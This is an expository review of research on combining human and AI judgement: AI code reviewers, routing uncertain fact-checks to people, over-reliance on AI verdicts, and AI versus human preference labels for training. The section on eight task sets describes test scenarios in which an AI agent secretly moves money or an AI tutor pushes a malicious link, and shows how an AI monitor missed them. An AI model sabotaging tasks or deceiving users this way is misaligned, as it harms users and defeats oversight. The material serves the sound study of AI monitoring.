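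AI critics have improved quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to public software projects. Half contained a bug that a human reviewer had caught before the project adopted the change, and half contained a bug that reviewers missed and that was found later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs within its first five comments. By July, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%.

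Yang and colleagues report that humans caught 50% of the bugs and that humans and the best AI together would catch 82.1%. The 50% results from how they chose the bugs, half of which people had already caught. The 82.1% is the average of 100% for those bugs and 64.2%, the AI's rate for the others. No human-AI team reviewed this code, and a real one would reach 82.1% only if people accepted every correct comment and still found everything they would have found unaided. The second condition is doubtful, given the developers who stopped searching outside the flagged places.

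Even on these generous terms, people add less to the AI's findings than they used to. With Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 68.2% for people and the AI together, about 20 points more than the AI alone. With Opus 5, people add about 10 points. Rejecting invented bugs was the human-AI team's clear advantage with CriticGPT. The benchmark can't show whether people are still needed for this, because Yang and colleagues counted only the real bugs each reviewer found.

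People and AI reviewers still notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT made only 10% of the comments that human reviewers made, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. Yang and colleagues found that people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at noticing severe bugs. The AI reviewers did much worse on a large company's private code than on public projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the public projects. Reviewers who have worked on such a project for years know things about it that the AI would have to search for.

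## Sending uncertain cases to people, with and without AI help

Texas sends test answers to people when its scoring engine has low confidence in a score. This kind of routing improves accuracy only if low confidence is a good predictor of the AI's mistakes and people do better than the AI on the low-confidence cases.

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, which provides a simple measure of doubt. One common way of routing works like this:

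1. Ask the AI judge the same question many times.
2. Take the most common answer as its verdict.
3. Take the share of runs that gave this answer as its confidence.
4. If the confidence is above a threshold, keep the verdict. Otherwise send the case to people and use their verdict.

Suppose an AI judge checks a sentence 40 times and calls it accurate 38 times. Its confidence is 0.95, so with a threshold of 0.62 its verdict stands. If it calls another sentence accurate only 24 times, its confidence is 0.60 and people decide. With two possible verdicts, the more common one always gets at least half the runs, so this threshold sends people only the sentences on which the AI's verdicts are almost evenly split.

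If the rule sends *n* of *N* cases to people, then

routing accuracy = AI accuracy + (*n* / *N*) × (people's accuracy on the *n* cases − AI accuracy on the *n* cases).

Sending uncertain cases to people improves the result as long as they are more accurate than the AI on those cases, even if they are less accurate overall.

### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave users around the start of 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

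The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with faulty formatting, which left about 33 on average. The human raters were 475 online workers who had no particular skill in fact-checking but could also search the web. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 human ratings.

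The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, a single rater on 75.1%, and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.) Routing with a threshold of 0.62 was right on 89.3%, better than either people or the AI alone.

Under the threshold, 280 of the 1,918 sentences (about 15%) went to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Using the majority's answers for these sentences therefore gets about 30 more right, which raises overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

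The same figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 sentences, and people about 82%. On the uncertain sentences, the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower and people's only 11 points lower. Routing worked because of this difference.

It also needed far less human work than having people judge every sentence. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, 280 sentences take about 1,500 ratings, compared with about 10,500 for all of them. But by the same arithmetic, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences that would never have reached a person.

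### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tried giving AI help to the people who received the uncertain sentences. The AI was less accurate than these people on those sentences, but its searches might still be useful when its conclusions were wrong.

In the researchers' example, the AI assessed a claim about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It quoted one website on how much vitamin C adults need (40 mg a day) and another on how much 100 g of strawberries contain (58.8 mg). It reasoned that strawberries are a good source and gave the verdict "accurate" with 95% confidence. The researchers could hide any part of this output. A rater shown only the evidence would see the two quotations and have to draw the conclusion herself.

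They compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
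| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did slightly better overall than raters without help, but they did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Bridgers (2024) warned in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given while the research was under way, that a promising average can hide the fact that people do worse with help when the AI is wrong.

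Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence to the full display did not eliminate over-reliance, even though the confidence was low on all these sentences and raters had read that the AI could be mistaken. Showing a verdict and confidence score without reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing only the verdict did not significantly reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the estimated effect was negative, so it may still do harm.

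A likely explanation is that the AI can reach the wrong verdict from good quotations. If it misreads a date in a reliable source, a rater who sees only the quotation can still read the date correctly, but a rater who also sees a confident explanation based on the wrong date may not check. Jain and colleagues recognise this possibility. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so some of the evidence behind the "wrong" verdicts was probably sound.

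Showing raters an argument for each verdict prevented over-reliance but didn't help them. This was a weak test of debate between AIs, because the model had not learned to argue both sides and raters had about twice as much text to read as in the next longest display. Some may have ignored the arguments.

Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI either. In a further experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than raters without help, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

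The advantage of evidence is less certain than it may look in the table. The overall gain of 6 points was statistically significant (*p* = 0.023), but with nine displays compared, one could easily reach that level by chance. Among raters who could earn the bonus, evidence was ahead by only 3.5 points, which was not significant. All forms of help also made raters slower.

These groups were too small for reliable majority verdicts, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 raters. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Sending those sentences to the raters gains 280/1,918 × 24, or 3.5 points over the AI alone. The researchers report an overall accuracy of 91.3%, which matches this calculation to within rounding.

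### What practice changed

Routing uncertain cases to people scored 91.3% with AI help and 89.3% without it, but the two groups of raters differed in more than the help they received. The group with AI help was open to everyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments, so many of them had practised. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain the higher score.

A later wave of experiments shows how much practice can matter. By then, raters had checked more facts for this project and for other teams. Individual raters without AI help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing uncertain sentences to the raters' majority verdict, still without AI help, brought overall accuracy to 90.3%.

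In the same wave, routing to raters who saw the evidence reached 90.5%. This is the fairest comparison of the two, because both groups came from the same pool at the same time. The difference is about four sentences in 1,918. Practised raters could probably find much of the evidence themselves.

The fullest display now made individual raters less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Those who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right on 70.0% of them, compared with 74.1% for raters without help. An assistant's mistakes do more harm to better raters, who would more often have been right without it. Routing to raters with the fullest display still scored 88.9%, better than the AI alone, but the developer would have paid for an assistant that made the result worse than routing to raters without help.

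We can't conclude that evidence accounts for the remaining gap between 90.3% and 91.3%, because the practised raters supplied only 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with 6.4 from the earlier group, and larger panels usually give better majority verdicts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study Jain led after leaving DeepMind, initially had the same problem. On one set of questions, it had 7.3 answers per question from people without help and only about 3.2 from people with it. The larger panel made working without help look better than it was, until the researchers removed the surplus answers.

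The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold for routing on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so part of the gain may be luck. Every threshold in a fairly wide range below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and similar thresholds worked best in the later wave, which is reassuring. But the later wave used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it can't show how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

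The answer key also came from people, who may have made some of the same mistakes as the online workers. Each time the key wrongly matches people's answer instead of the AI's, correcting it lowers people's score by one sentence and raises the AI's by one. Routing to the first group gained only about 30 sentences, so 15 such errors among the 280 would cancel the gain. Jain and colleagues checked some of the answers by hand and found them very accurate, but trained people are also most likely to make mistakes on the sentences where an AI is evenly split.

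### Routing on eight kinds of task

Fact-checking suits routing because people can look up what they don't know. In another study directed by Jain, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a much wider range of tasks. The eight sets of questions included factual questions that need a web search, questions about long stories, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. In three of the sets, the judge read a conversation or a record of an AI's actions and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

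The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took the most common answer. They measured confidence by averaging the model's own confidence ratings across the runs that gave this answer. They used 40% of the questions to calibrate these ratings and set the thresholds, and the other 952 for testing. About 420 online workers also answered the questions, and three answers per question counted towards the majority.

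| | Share of the 952 questions right |
|---|---|
| People, majority verdict | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |
| Perfect routing | 77.8% |

Routing gained 0.4 points, or four questions: three web-search questions and one science question. The experiment was far too small to distinguish this gain from zero, as Xu and colleagues say.

Part of the difficulty was that people had little to add. Only people were right on 85 questions (8.9%), only the AI was right on 266, and neither was right on 211. To beat the AI, a rule had to choose the correct answer on more than three-quarters of the questions that only one of them got right. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers had mostly compared language models' accuracy with people's, and had paid less attention to how the errors of each were distributed.

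The larger problem was finding the 85 questions. The rule sent only nine of them to people. On average, the AI's confidence was 0.65 on these 85, around 0.8 on questions it got right, and 0.52 on questions that both it and people got wrong. A low threshold therefore mostly sends people questions that they can't answer either, while a high one also sends them many that the AI would have got right. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have gained only 0.6 points.

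On the deception detection tasks, confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones across the three deception sets, the right answer had the higher confidence only about half the time, as it would if confidence were assigned at random. Rescaling the confidence can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order in which answers are ranked.

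Yet good routing could have improved accuracy most on these sets. In one of them, an AI agent carried out office tasks and sometimes also committed sabotage. The AI judge was right on 57.8% of the records and people on 42.2%, but perfect routing would have raised accuracy to 79.7%. People caught tricks that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught wrong amounts hidden in routine transactions. In another set, people noticed when a chatbot was trying to get someone's email address, and the AI noticed suspicious links.

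### Suggestions and smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of help on the questions the AI was least confident about. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 such questions, this raised the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from questions the AI answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. But people with help did no worse on these questions than people without it, so the result falls short of the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found with verdicts and reasoning.

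In the second form of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions where its confidence was below 0.8 and could correct its answers to the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. In principle, this is routing within a single case, with people doing only the parts where the AI has low confidence.

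The method worked best on factual questions with several steps, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. Someone can look up the year and then the election. On 20 uncertain questions from the web-search set, the method was right on 55%, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the AI. It also appeared to help with long stories, raising accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%. But the AI answered almost all the smaller questions about the stories itself, and it scored the same 62.5% alone, so it was in effect replacing people.

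On deception, the method got all 17 questions wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It was confident about every answer, so no person had to answer any of them.

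Random guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the final answers probably often failed to address the question. The AI's own questions determined what people would look at, and its confidence measured only how well it had answered them. An exam board could make the same mistake by using an AI to split essays into facts for people to check. They could then verify every date in an essay without checking whether the essay answers the question.

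Shi and colleagues later rewrote the instructions to keep the smaller questions tied to the original task. They also changed the suggestions to show three answers in random order, without the AI's confidence. After these changes, when the AI was wrong, panels without help were right about 36% of the time, while panels with either form of help were right only 21% or 22% of the time. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to this gap.

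Suggestions lowered accuracy most on the web-search questions, by 26 points. The model that wrote them had no access to a search engine. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, raters saw the evidence the AI had found but not its conclusion. An answer without evidence gives a person nothing to check and may discourage them from searching.

### Why routing worked in one study and hardly at all in the other

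The obvious difference between the two main studies is the size of the gap between people and AI. The AI led the raters' majority by 7 points in the fact-checking experiment, and it led by 19 points in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. A larger gap generally leaves fewer questions that only people get right.

The routing formula depends on who does better on the uncertain cases, not on overall accuracy, and the studies differed sharply on this. When the fact-checking AI was unsure, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 60%. On the 122 least certain questions in the later study, the majority answer from people was right 35% of the time and the AI's answer 38%. The AI was often unsure because a question was hard for everyone, and a person who is sent a difficult chemistry question may well know less chemistry than the AI does.

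Results on the web-search questions support this explanation. On the 20 uncertain questions, people without help scored 45% and the AI scored 30%. The web-search set was also the only one in which routing achieved a substantial part of the possible gain. Twenty questions are too few to prove much on their own, but the result is consistent with the fact-checking experiment.

The choice of threshold explains much less. Jain and colleagues picked theirs on the evaluation data. Xu and colleagues did not, but doing so would have raised their gain only from 0.4 to 0.6 points. The quality of the human verdicts may have mattered more, because the fact-checking panels were larger. The people in Xu and colleagues' study could also use other AI tools, provided they did not rely on them exclusively. If many used these tools, their mistakes would have been more like the AI's, leaving fewer questions that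 only people got right.

Shi and colleagues' study is a useful test of the first explanation because people and AI were almost equally accurate. It used 3,957 questions related to AI safety, from sets chosen because AI models still made many mistakes on them.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People, majority verdict | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
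| Only people right | Not reported | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Routing, compared with the better of the two | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

Closing the gap in accuracy was not enough to make routing work well without a reliable sign of when to follow people. Perfect routing would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, nearly 13 points more than the AI alone. Yet across 260 combinations of question set, model, confidence measure and form of help, the best routing rule for each was on average slightly worse than always using whichever was better, people or the AI, although some combinations did gain.

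None of these studies used essays, and all relied on online workers. An experienced examiner is better equipped to mark an essay whose AI mark is uncertain than an online worker is to answer a chemistry question. To test whether examiners mark such essays more accurately than the AI, an exam board could have them mark a few hundred of the most uncertain ones without seeing the AI's marks, then compare both sets of marks with a panel's. If the examiners' marks were no closer to the panel's than the AI's were, sending them those essays would cost money without improving accuracy.

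The differences Xu and colleagues found suggest that cases could also be routed by kind rather than by confidence, for example with attempts at social manipulation going to people and technical threats to the AI. Shi and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to judge from each question whether people or the AI would be more likely to get it right. This method found more of the AI's mistakes than a rule based on agreement between runs, but it also overruled the AI more often when the AI was right.

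## Training models on AI preferences, human preferences or both

A preference label, unlike a fact-checker's verdict on a sentence, matters only through the model it helps to train. To compare human labels with AI labels, researchers therefore have to train a model on each kind and compare the two models.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the first direct comparison of this kind in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, released in 2023 and published at the ICML conference in 2024. Their main task was summarising posts from Reddit, a discussion website. They also trained chatbots to be helpful or harmless.

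### From two answers to a trained model

For summaries, the procedure has five steps:

1. A small language model learns to summarise posts by imitating example summaries, or demonstrations. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. Language models write two summaries of each post.
3. A judge picks the better one, which gives a preference label.
4. A reward model learns from the labels to score any summary.
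5. The small model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

RLHF and RLAIF differ only at step 3. For RLHF, Lee and colleagues used 92,000 comparisons that people had already made for OpenAI. For RLAIF, they had PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, judge the same pairs.

The AI judge read a definition of a good summary, the post and both summaries. It explained which summary was better and then answered "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They asked about every pair twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because language models can favour a position. The largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version in 56%. The label for each summary was the average of its two probabilities. For example, if the judge gave summary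 A a probability of 0.9 when A came first and 0.5 when it came second, the label for A was 0.7.

With a human label, training the reward model lowers the penalty −log P, as described earlier. With an AI label, it lowers

−[*q* log P + (1 − *q*) log(1 − P)],

where *q* is the judge's probability for summary A and P is the reward model's. If *q* is 1, this is the same as the loss for a human label in favour of A. If *q* is 0.7, the loss is lowest when P is also 0.7, which means a gap of 0.85 between the two scores. Under a human label, a wider gap always gives a lower loss, even if the rater found the choice very close.

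Step 5 combines the reward with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, the combined score for a single summary is

0.95 × reward − 0.05 × log(*p* / *p*₀),

where *p* is the trained model's probability of writing that summary and *p*₀ is the starting model's. If the reward is 2 and the summary has become 20 times as likely, the score is 1.90 − 0.15 = 1.75.

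Many later studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the model that best balances reward against drift makes good answers more likely by a predictable amount. An answer's reward therefore equals β log(*p* / *p*₀) plus a constant, which cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. Here *p* and *p*₀ are the answer's probabilities under the trained model and the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. DPO puts these rewards into the formula for P. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved the other's. Leaving out the constant, their rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, and P is 0.53. More training moves the two probabilities further apart. The labels have the same form as before, so an AI judge can still supply them in place of a person.

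### A tie on summaries and a lead on harmlessness

Lee and colleagues had people rank the summaries and the helpful answers, and rate separately whether each answer from the harmless chatbots was harmful.

| | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

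The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained with AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. The lead on harmlessness is significant, and the starting model scored only 64%. A weakness of this measure is that a chatbot that refused every request would score 100%.

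The trained models also wrote longer summaries than the starting model, averaging about 160 characters compared with 132, and people may prefer longer summaries. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at equal length, the models would beat the starting model 59% of the time when trained on AI labels and 61% when trained on human ones. The two kinds of label still performed about equally well, but adjusting for length removed more than half of the gain over the starting model.

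The comparison is fair because the pairs, the starting model and the training method were the same for both kinds of label. The only exception was that the two reward models for summaries began from different versions of PaLM 2, in each case the one that gave higher accuracy. But each approach also used some of the other kind of judgement. The researchers chose the AI judge's instructions by checking its labels against several thousand human ones for each task. They also used a language model to help pick the final version of each trained model, including those trained on human labels.

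They held the number of pairs equal, not the cost. They estimated that a human label for a pair of summaries cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. At those prices, 92,000 labels would cost about $62,000 from people and $5,500 from the AI, and $5,500 would buy only about 8,200 human labels. A tie at equal numbers therefore strongly favours AI labels if money is short. It is less relevant to a developer who already has the human labels and is deciding whether to add AI ones.

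### Adding AI labels to human ones

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together, then used it to train a new model. People preferred the new model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained using human labels alone. The difference is not statistically significant, and the two trained models roughly tied when people compared them directly. After the correction for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. Adding AI labels therefore showed no benefit in this experiment and may have done slight harm.

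This is not very surprising, because pooled labels don't indicate which judge the reward model should follow. If a person prefers A and the AI is certain that B is better, the combined loss is lowest when P is 0.5, so the reward model learns that A and B are equally good. Pooling has much the same problem as settling disagreements by tossing a coin, which did worse than following the AI every time in the earlier example of the hundred essays.

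Lee and colleagues suggest two other arrangements, neither of which they tried. A developer could train on AI labels first and then have people compare the improved model's answers, or it could collect far more AI labels than human ones, since AI labels cost much less.

In Constitutional AI, people judged helpfulness and, as *Self-Judge* (2024) describes, the AI judged answers to harmful prompts. Dividing the labels this way avoids the problem with pooling, because the two judges can't contradict each other on the same criterion. Google's later results fit this division fairly well, because AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness and no better on helpfulness. But Anthropic did not compare human and AI feedback directly, as Lee and colleagues point out. The success of Constitutional AI therefore can't show that dividing the labels was better than using one judge for both criteria.

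### A less accurate reward model and an equally good chatbot

Lee and colleagues also checked how often each reward model agreed with human choices left out of its training data. The results look inconsistent with the tie.

| Agreement with human choices | Reward model trained on AI labels | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful answers | 67.8% | 76.0% |
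| Harmless answers | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The reward models trained on AI labels did worse on all three tasks than those trained on human labels, but the models trained with them did as well on two of the tasks and better on the third.

Part of the explanation is that the test favoured human labels because, as Lee and colleagues note, the test choices came from the same collections as the human training labels. If the raters for one collection had a habit, such as preferring summaries that end with the poster's question, a reward model trained on their labels would learn the habit and score better on the test. Other people later judged the finished summaries, and they might not share the habit.

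The percentages also understate how close the reward models are to perfect, because people agreed with each other on only 73–77% of the summary pairs. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs, and each departs from a shared standard independently, each matches the standard about 85% of the time. A reward model that followed the standard perfectly would therefore score only about 85%.

Finally, the agreement rate is an average over existing pairs of answers, while training uses the reward model to score new answers. The rate also counts random and systematic mistakes equally, although systematic mistakes do far more harm in training.

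A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. Lee and colleagues made two sets of AI labels for the same summaries, one with a one-line instruction and one with detailed definitions and a request to reason first. The reward model trained on the first set agreed with people 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the second. But people preferred the summaries of the model trained on the second set in 59% of comparisons. With only one pair of models, the experiment doesn't show that agreement is useless as a guide, but it does support the researchers' view that the only reliable test of a reward model is to train with it and have people judge the result.

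### Better labels or better demonstrations

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether much of the reported gain from AI labels came from using a stronger model to judge answers than to write the demonstrations. In many open projects at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the demonstrations and its stronger successor GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers, although GPT-4 could have written the demonstrations too. The trained model might have improved at the second stage simply because it was now learning from GPT-4.

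The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection with answers from GPT-3.5, and trained several open models in different ways:

- One version imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- Another imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%.
- A third imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and used no preference labels.

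GPT-4 then compared each version's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For most of the open models, training on GPT-4's preferences after imitating GPT-3.5 raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 without the preference stage did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the pairs, the preference stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

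The test kept the prompts the same. It also favoured preference training, because GPT-4 both supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers, using the same instructions. A model trained on GPT-4's preferences should do well when GPT-4 judges its answers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model in training wrote answers too poor to learn much from. They simulated a weak student whose answers ranked around the 40th percentile of all possible answers and a teacher whose answers ranked around the 80th. The student improved by learning from comparisons between its own answers, but it improved more by imitating the teacher, because it rarely wrote an answer as good as the teacher's.

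Another of their experiments suggests that this account is incomplete, because the choice of model mattered far more than whose answers it learned from. They trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on pairs that included each other's answers. Mistral's win rate fell only from 71.1% to 68.5% with answers from Llama, the weaker model, and Llama's rose only from 45.0% to 47.6% with Mistral's.

The criticism could also apply to Lee and colleagues. Their starting model had learned from summaries on Reddit, and a much larger model then judged pairs of summaries. Imitating the larger model's summaries might have worked as well as learning from its preferences. A stronger judge can account for part of a gain, but Lee and colleagues also found gains without one. When the judge was the same size as the model being trained, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.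 For helpful answers, the researchers had the starting model itself rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. People preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also argues that the judge need not be among the best models. As a middle way between human and AI feedback, it proposes training a weak model on some labelled pairs and then having it label many more.

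None of this shows that human preference labels are unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues used no human labels, and they caution against extending their result to RLHF. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so their comparisons can train a model to give better answers than they could write themselves. Comparing has less of an advantage over writing for an AI, and may even take more compute, because the AI has to read two full answers first.

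### Choosing which pairs people label

If human labels are scarce, a developer can spend them on the pairs that would teach the reward model most. Liu, Shi and Sun describe how statisticians measure this. For a simple reward model that weighs one feature of the answers, the information in a comparison is

P(1 − P) × (difference in the feature)².

When the reward model gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, P(1 − P) is 0.25. When it gives one answer a 95% chance, the value is about 0.05, so a label on that pair carries about a fifth as much information if the answers in both pairs differ by the same amount. A label is also less useful if the rater often picks the worse answer, so some methods choose the pair and the rater together.

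In *RLTHF*, a Microsoft study, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for the AI judge's mistakes. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they then take the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose and subtract its score for the answer GPT-4o rejected. Suppose GPT-4o usually chooses summaries that include the poster's question, but in one pair it chose the summary that leaves the question out. The reward model has learned the general pattern, so it may score the chosen summary lower, which suggests that the label is wrong.

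The method sorts the pairs by this difference:

- If the difference is large and positive, GPT-4o's label stays.
- If it is strongly negative, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.
- People label pairs just above that point, where the label is doubtful but not clearly wrong.

A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI ones, and the process repeats. The human labels appear several times in the training set so the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them. The final reward model labels the whole collection, and a chatbot trains on the result.

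The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI judge, chose each trained model's answers over the starting model's. In the two mixed designs, people labelled 6% of the chat pairs and 7% of the summary pairs.

| Source of labels | Anthropic's chat pairs | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
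| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The two mixed designs used the same number of human labels, so the extra 5.6 and 2.5 points did not come from more human work. They may not have come from the choice of pairs either, because the design with selected pairs also filtered out doubtful AI labels, repeated the human labels and relabelled the whole collection. For the chat pairs, five rounds of selected human labels without filtering or repetition raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With filtering and repetition, accuracy reached 87.7%. With filtering and repetition but no human labels, it stayed at 75.7%. The large gain required both human labels and a way to keep thousands of wrong AI labels from outweighing them.

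Models trained with 6% or 7% of the human labels did better than models trained with all of them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to their cleaning of the data, since human labels also contain mistakes. That is plausible, but to test it they would have to clean the full set of human labels in the same way and train on that. The final judge was also an AI, but a general bias towards models trained on AI labels can't easily explain the result, because the models trained only on AI labels came last.

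Their accuracy figures are also hard to compare. After the final relabelling, a reward model matched 91.8% of human choices on Anthropic's chat pairs. Lee and colleagues, using human labels from the same source, reached 76.0% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. A difference that large suggests that the two studies used different selections of pairs or very different reward models, so it is not good evidence that a few human labels work better than Google's full set.

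The method can miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do the same. Its scores will then match GPT-4o's worst labels, so those pairs won't be flagged for human review. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also have people check a small sample of the most trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data. With 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks, which would reveal a judge that was wrong a third of the time. But a bias that spoiled 2% of the labels would show up only once or twice.

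### People as examples and examiners

In the next design, people mostly guide and test the AI judge. Skywork, an AI company, collected 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). People checked labels only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs.

In that stage, people labelled a "gold" set and AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set. A reward model was trained on the silver labels and tested on the gold ones. For each gold pair, the program then fetched similar unlabelled pairs, with more for those the reward model handled worse. If the reward model picked the wrong answer, the program fetched eight pairs. If it picked the right one with probability *p*, the program fetched 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% confidence and one at 90%. The AI judges then labelled the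 new pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The cycle ran eight times.

The AI judges label the new hard cases by following examples that people have labelled, instead of sending those cases to people. Each human label, whether careful or careless, can therefore influence many AI labels. The raters who produced the gold labels could also consult search engines and language models, as long as they made the final judgement themselves. This is a form of AI assistance to human judgement.

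The second stage was fully automated. It used the best reward model from the first stage, and another trained only on human-checked labels, to select which of the millions of remaining pairs to keep or relabel.

One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model averaged 73.8 and was nearly nine times as large. The models differ in their data and in the language models they started from, so this comparison can't show which difference raised the score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues therefore also ran ablations, which test a method with parts of it removed. They conclude that human labelling, AI labelling guided by human examples, and the strict rules for raters all mattered, and that data quality contributed as well as quantity. This supports curating data with human guidance over leaving curation entirely to the AI,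 at least for scores on these tests.

Such scores measure the reward model rather than the chatbot trained with it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that scores on the most widely used test of reward models are only weakly, and sometimes inversely, related to how well the models work in practice. They also report good results in later use, but Lee and colleagues' experience is a reason to look at the trained chatbot before deciding how much the human labels helped.

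### Dividing a fixed budget

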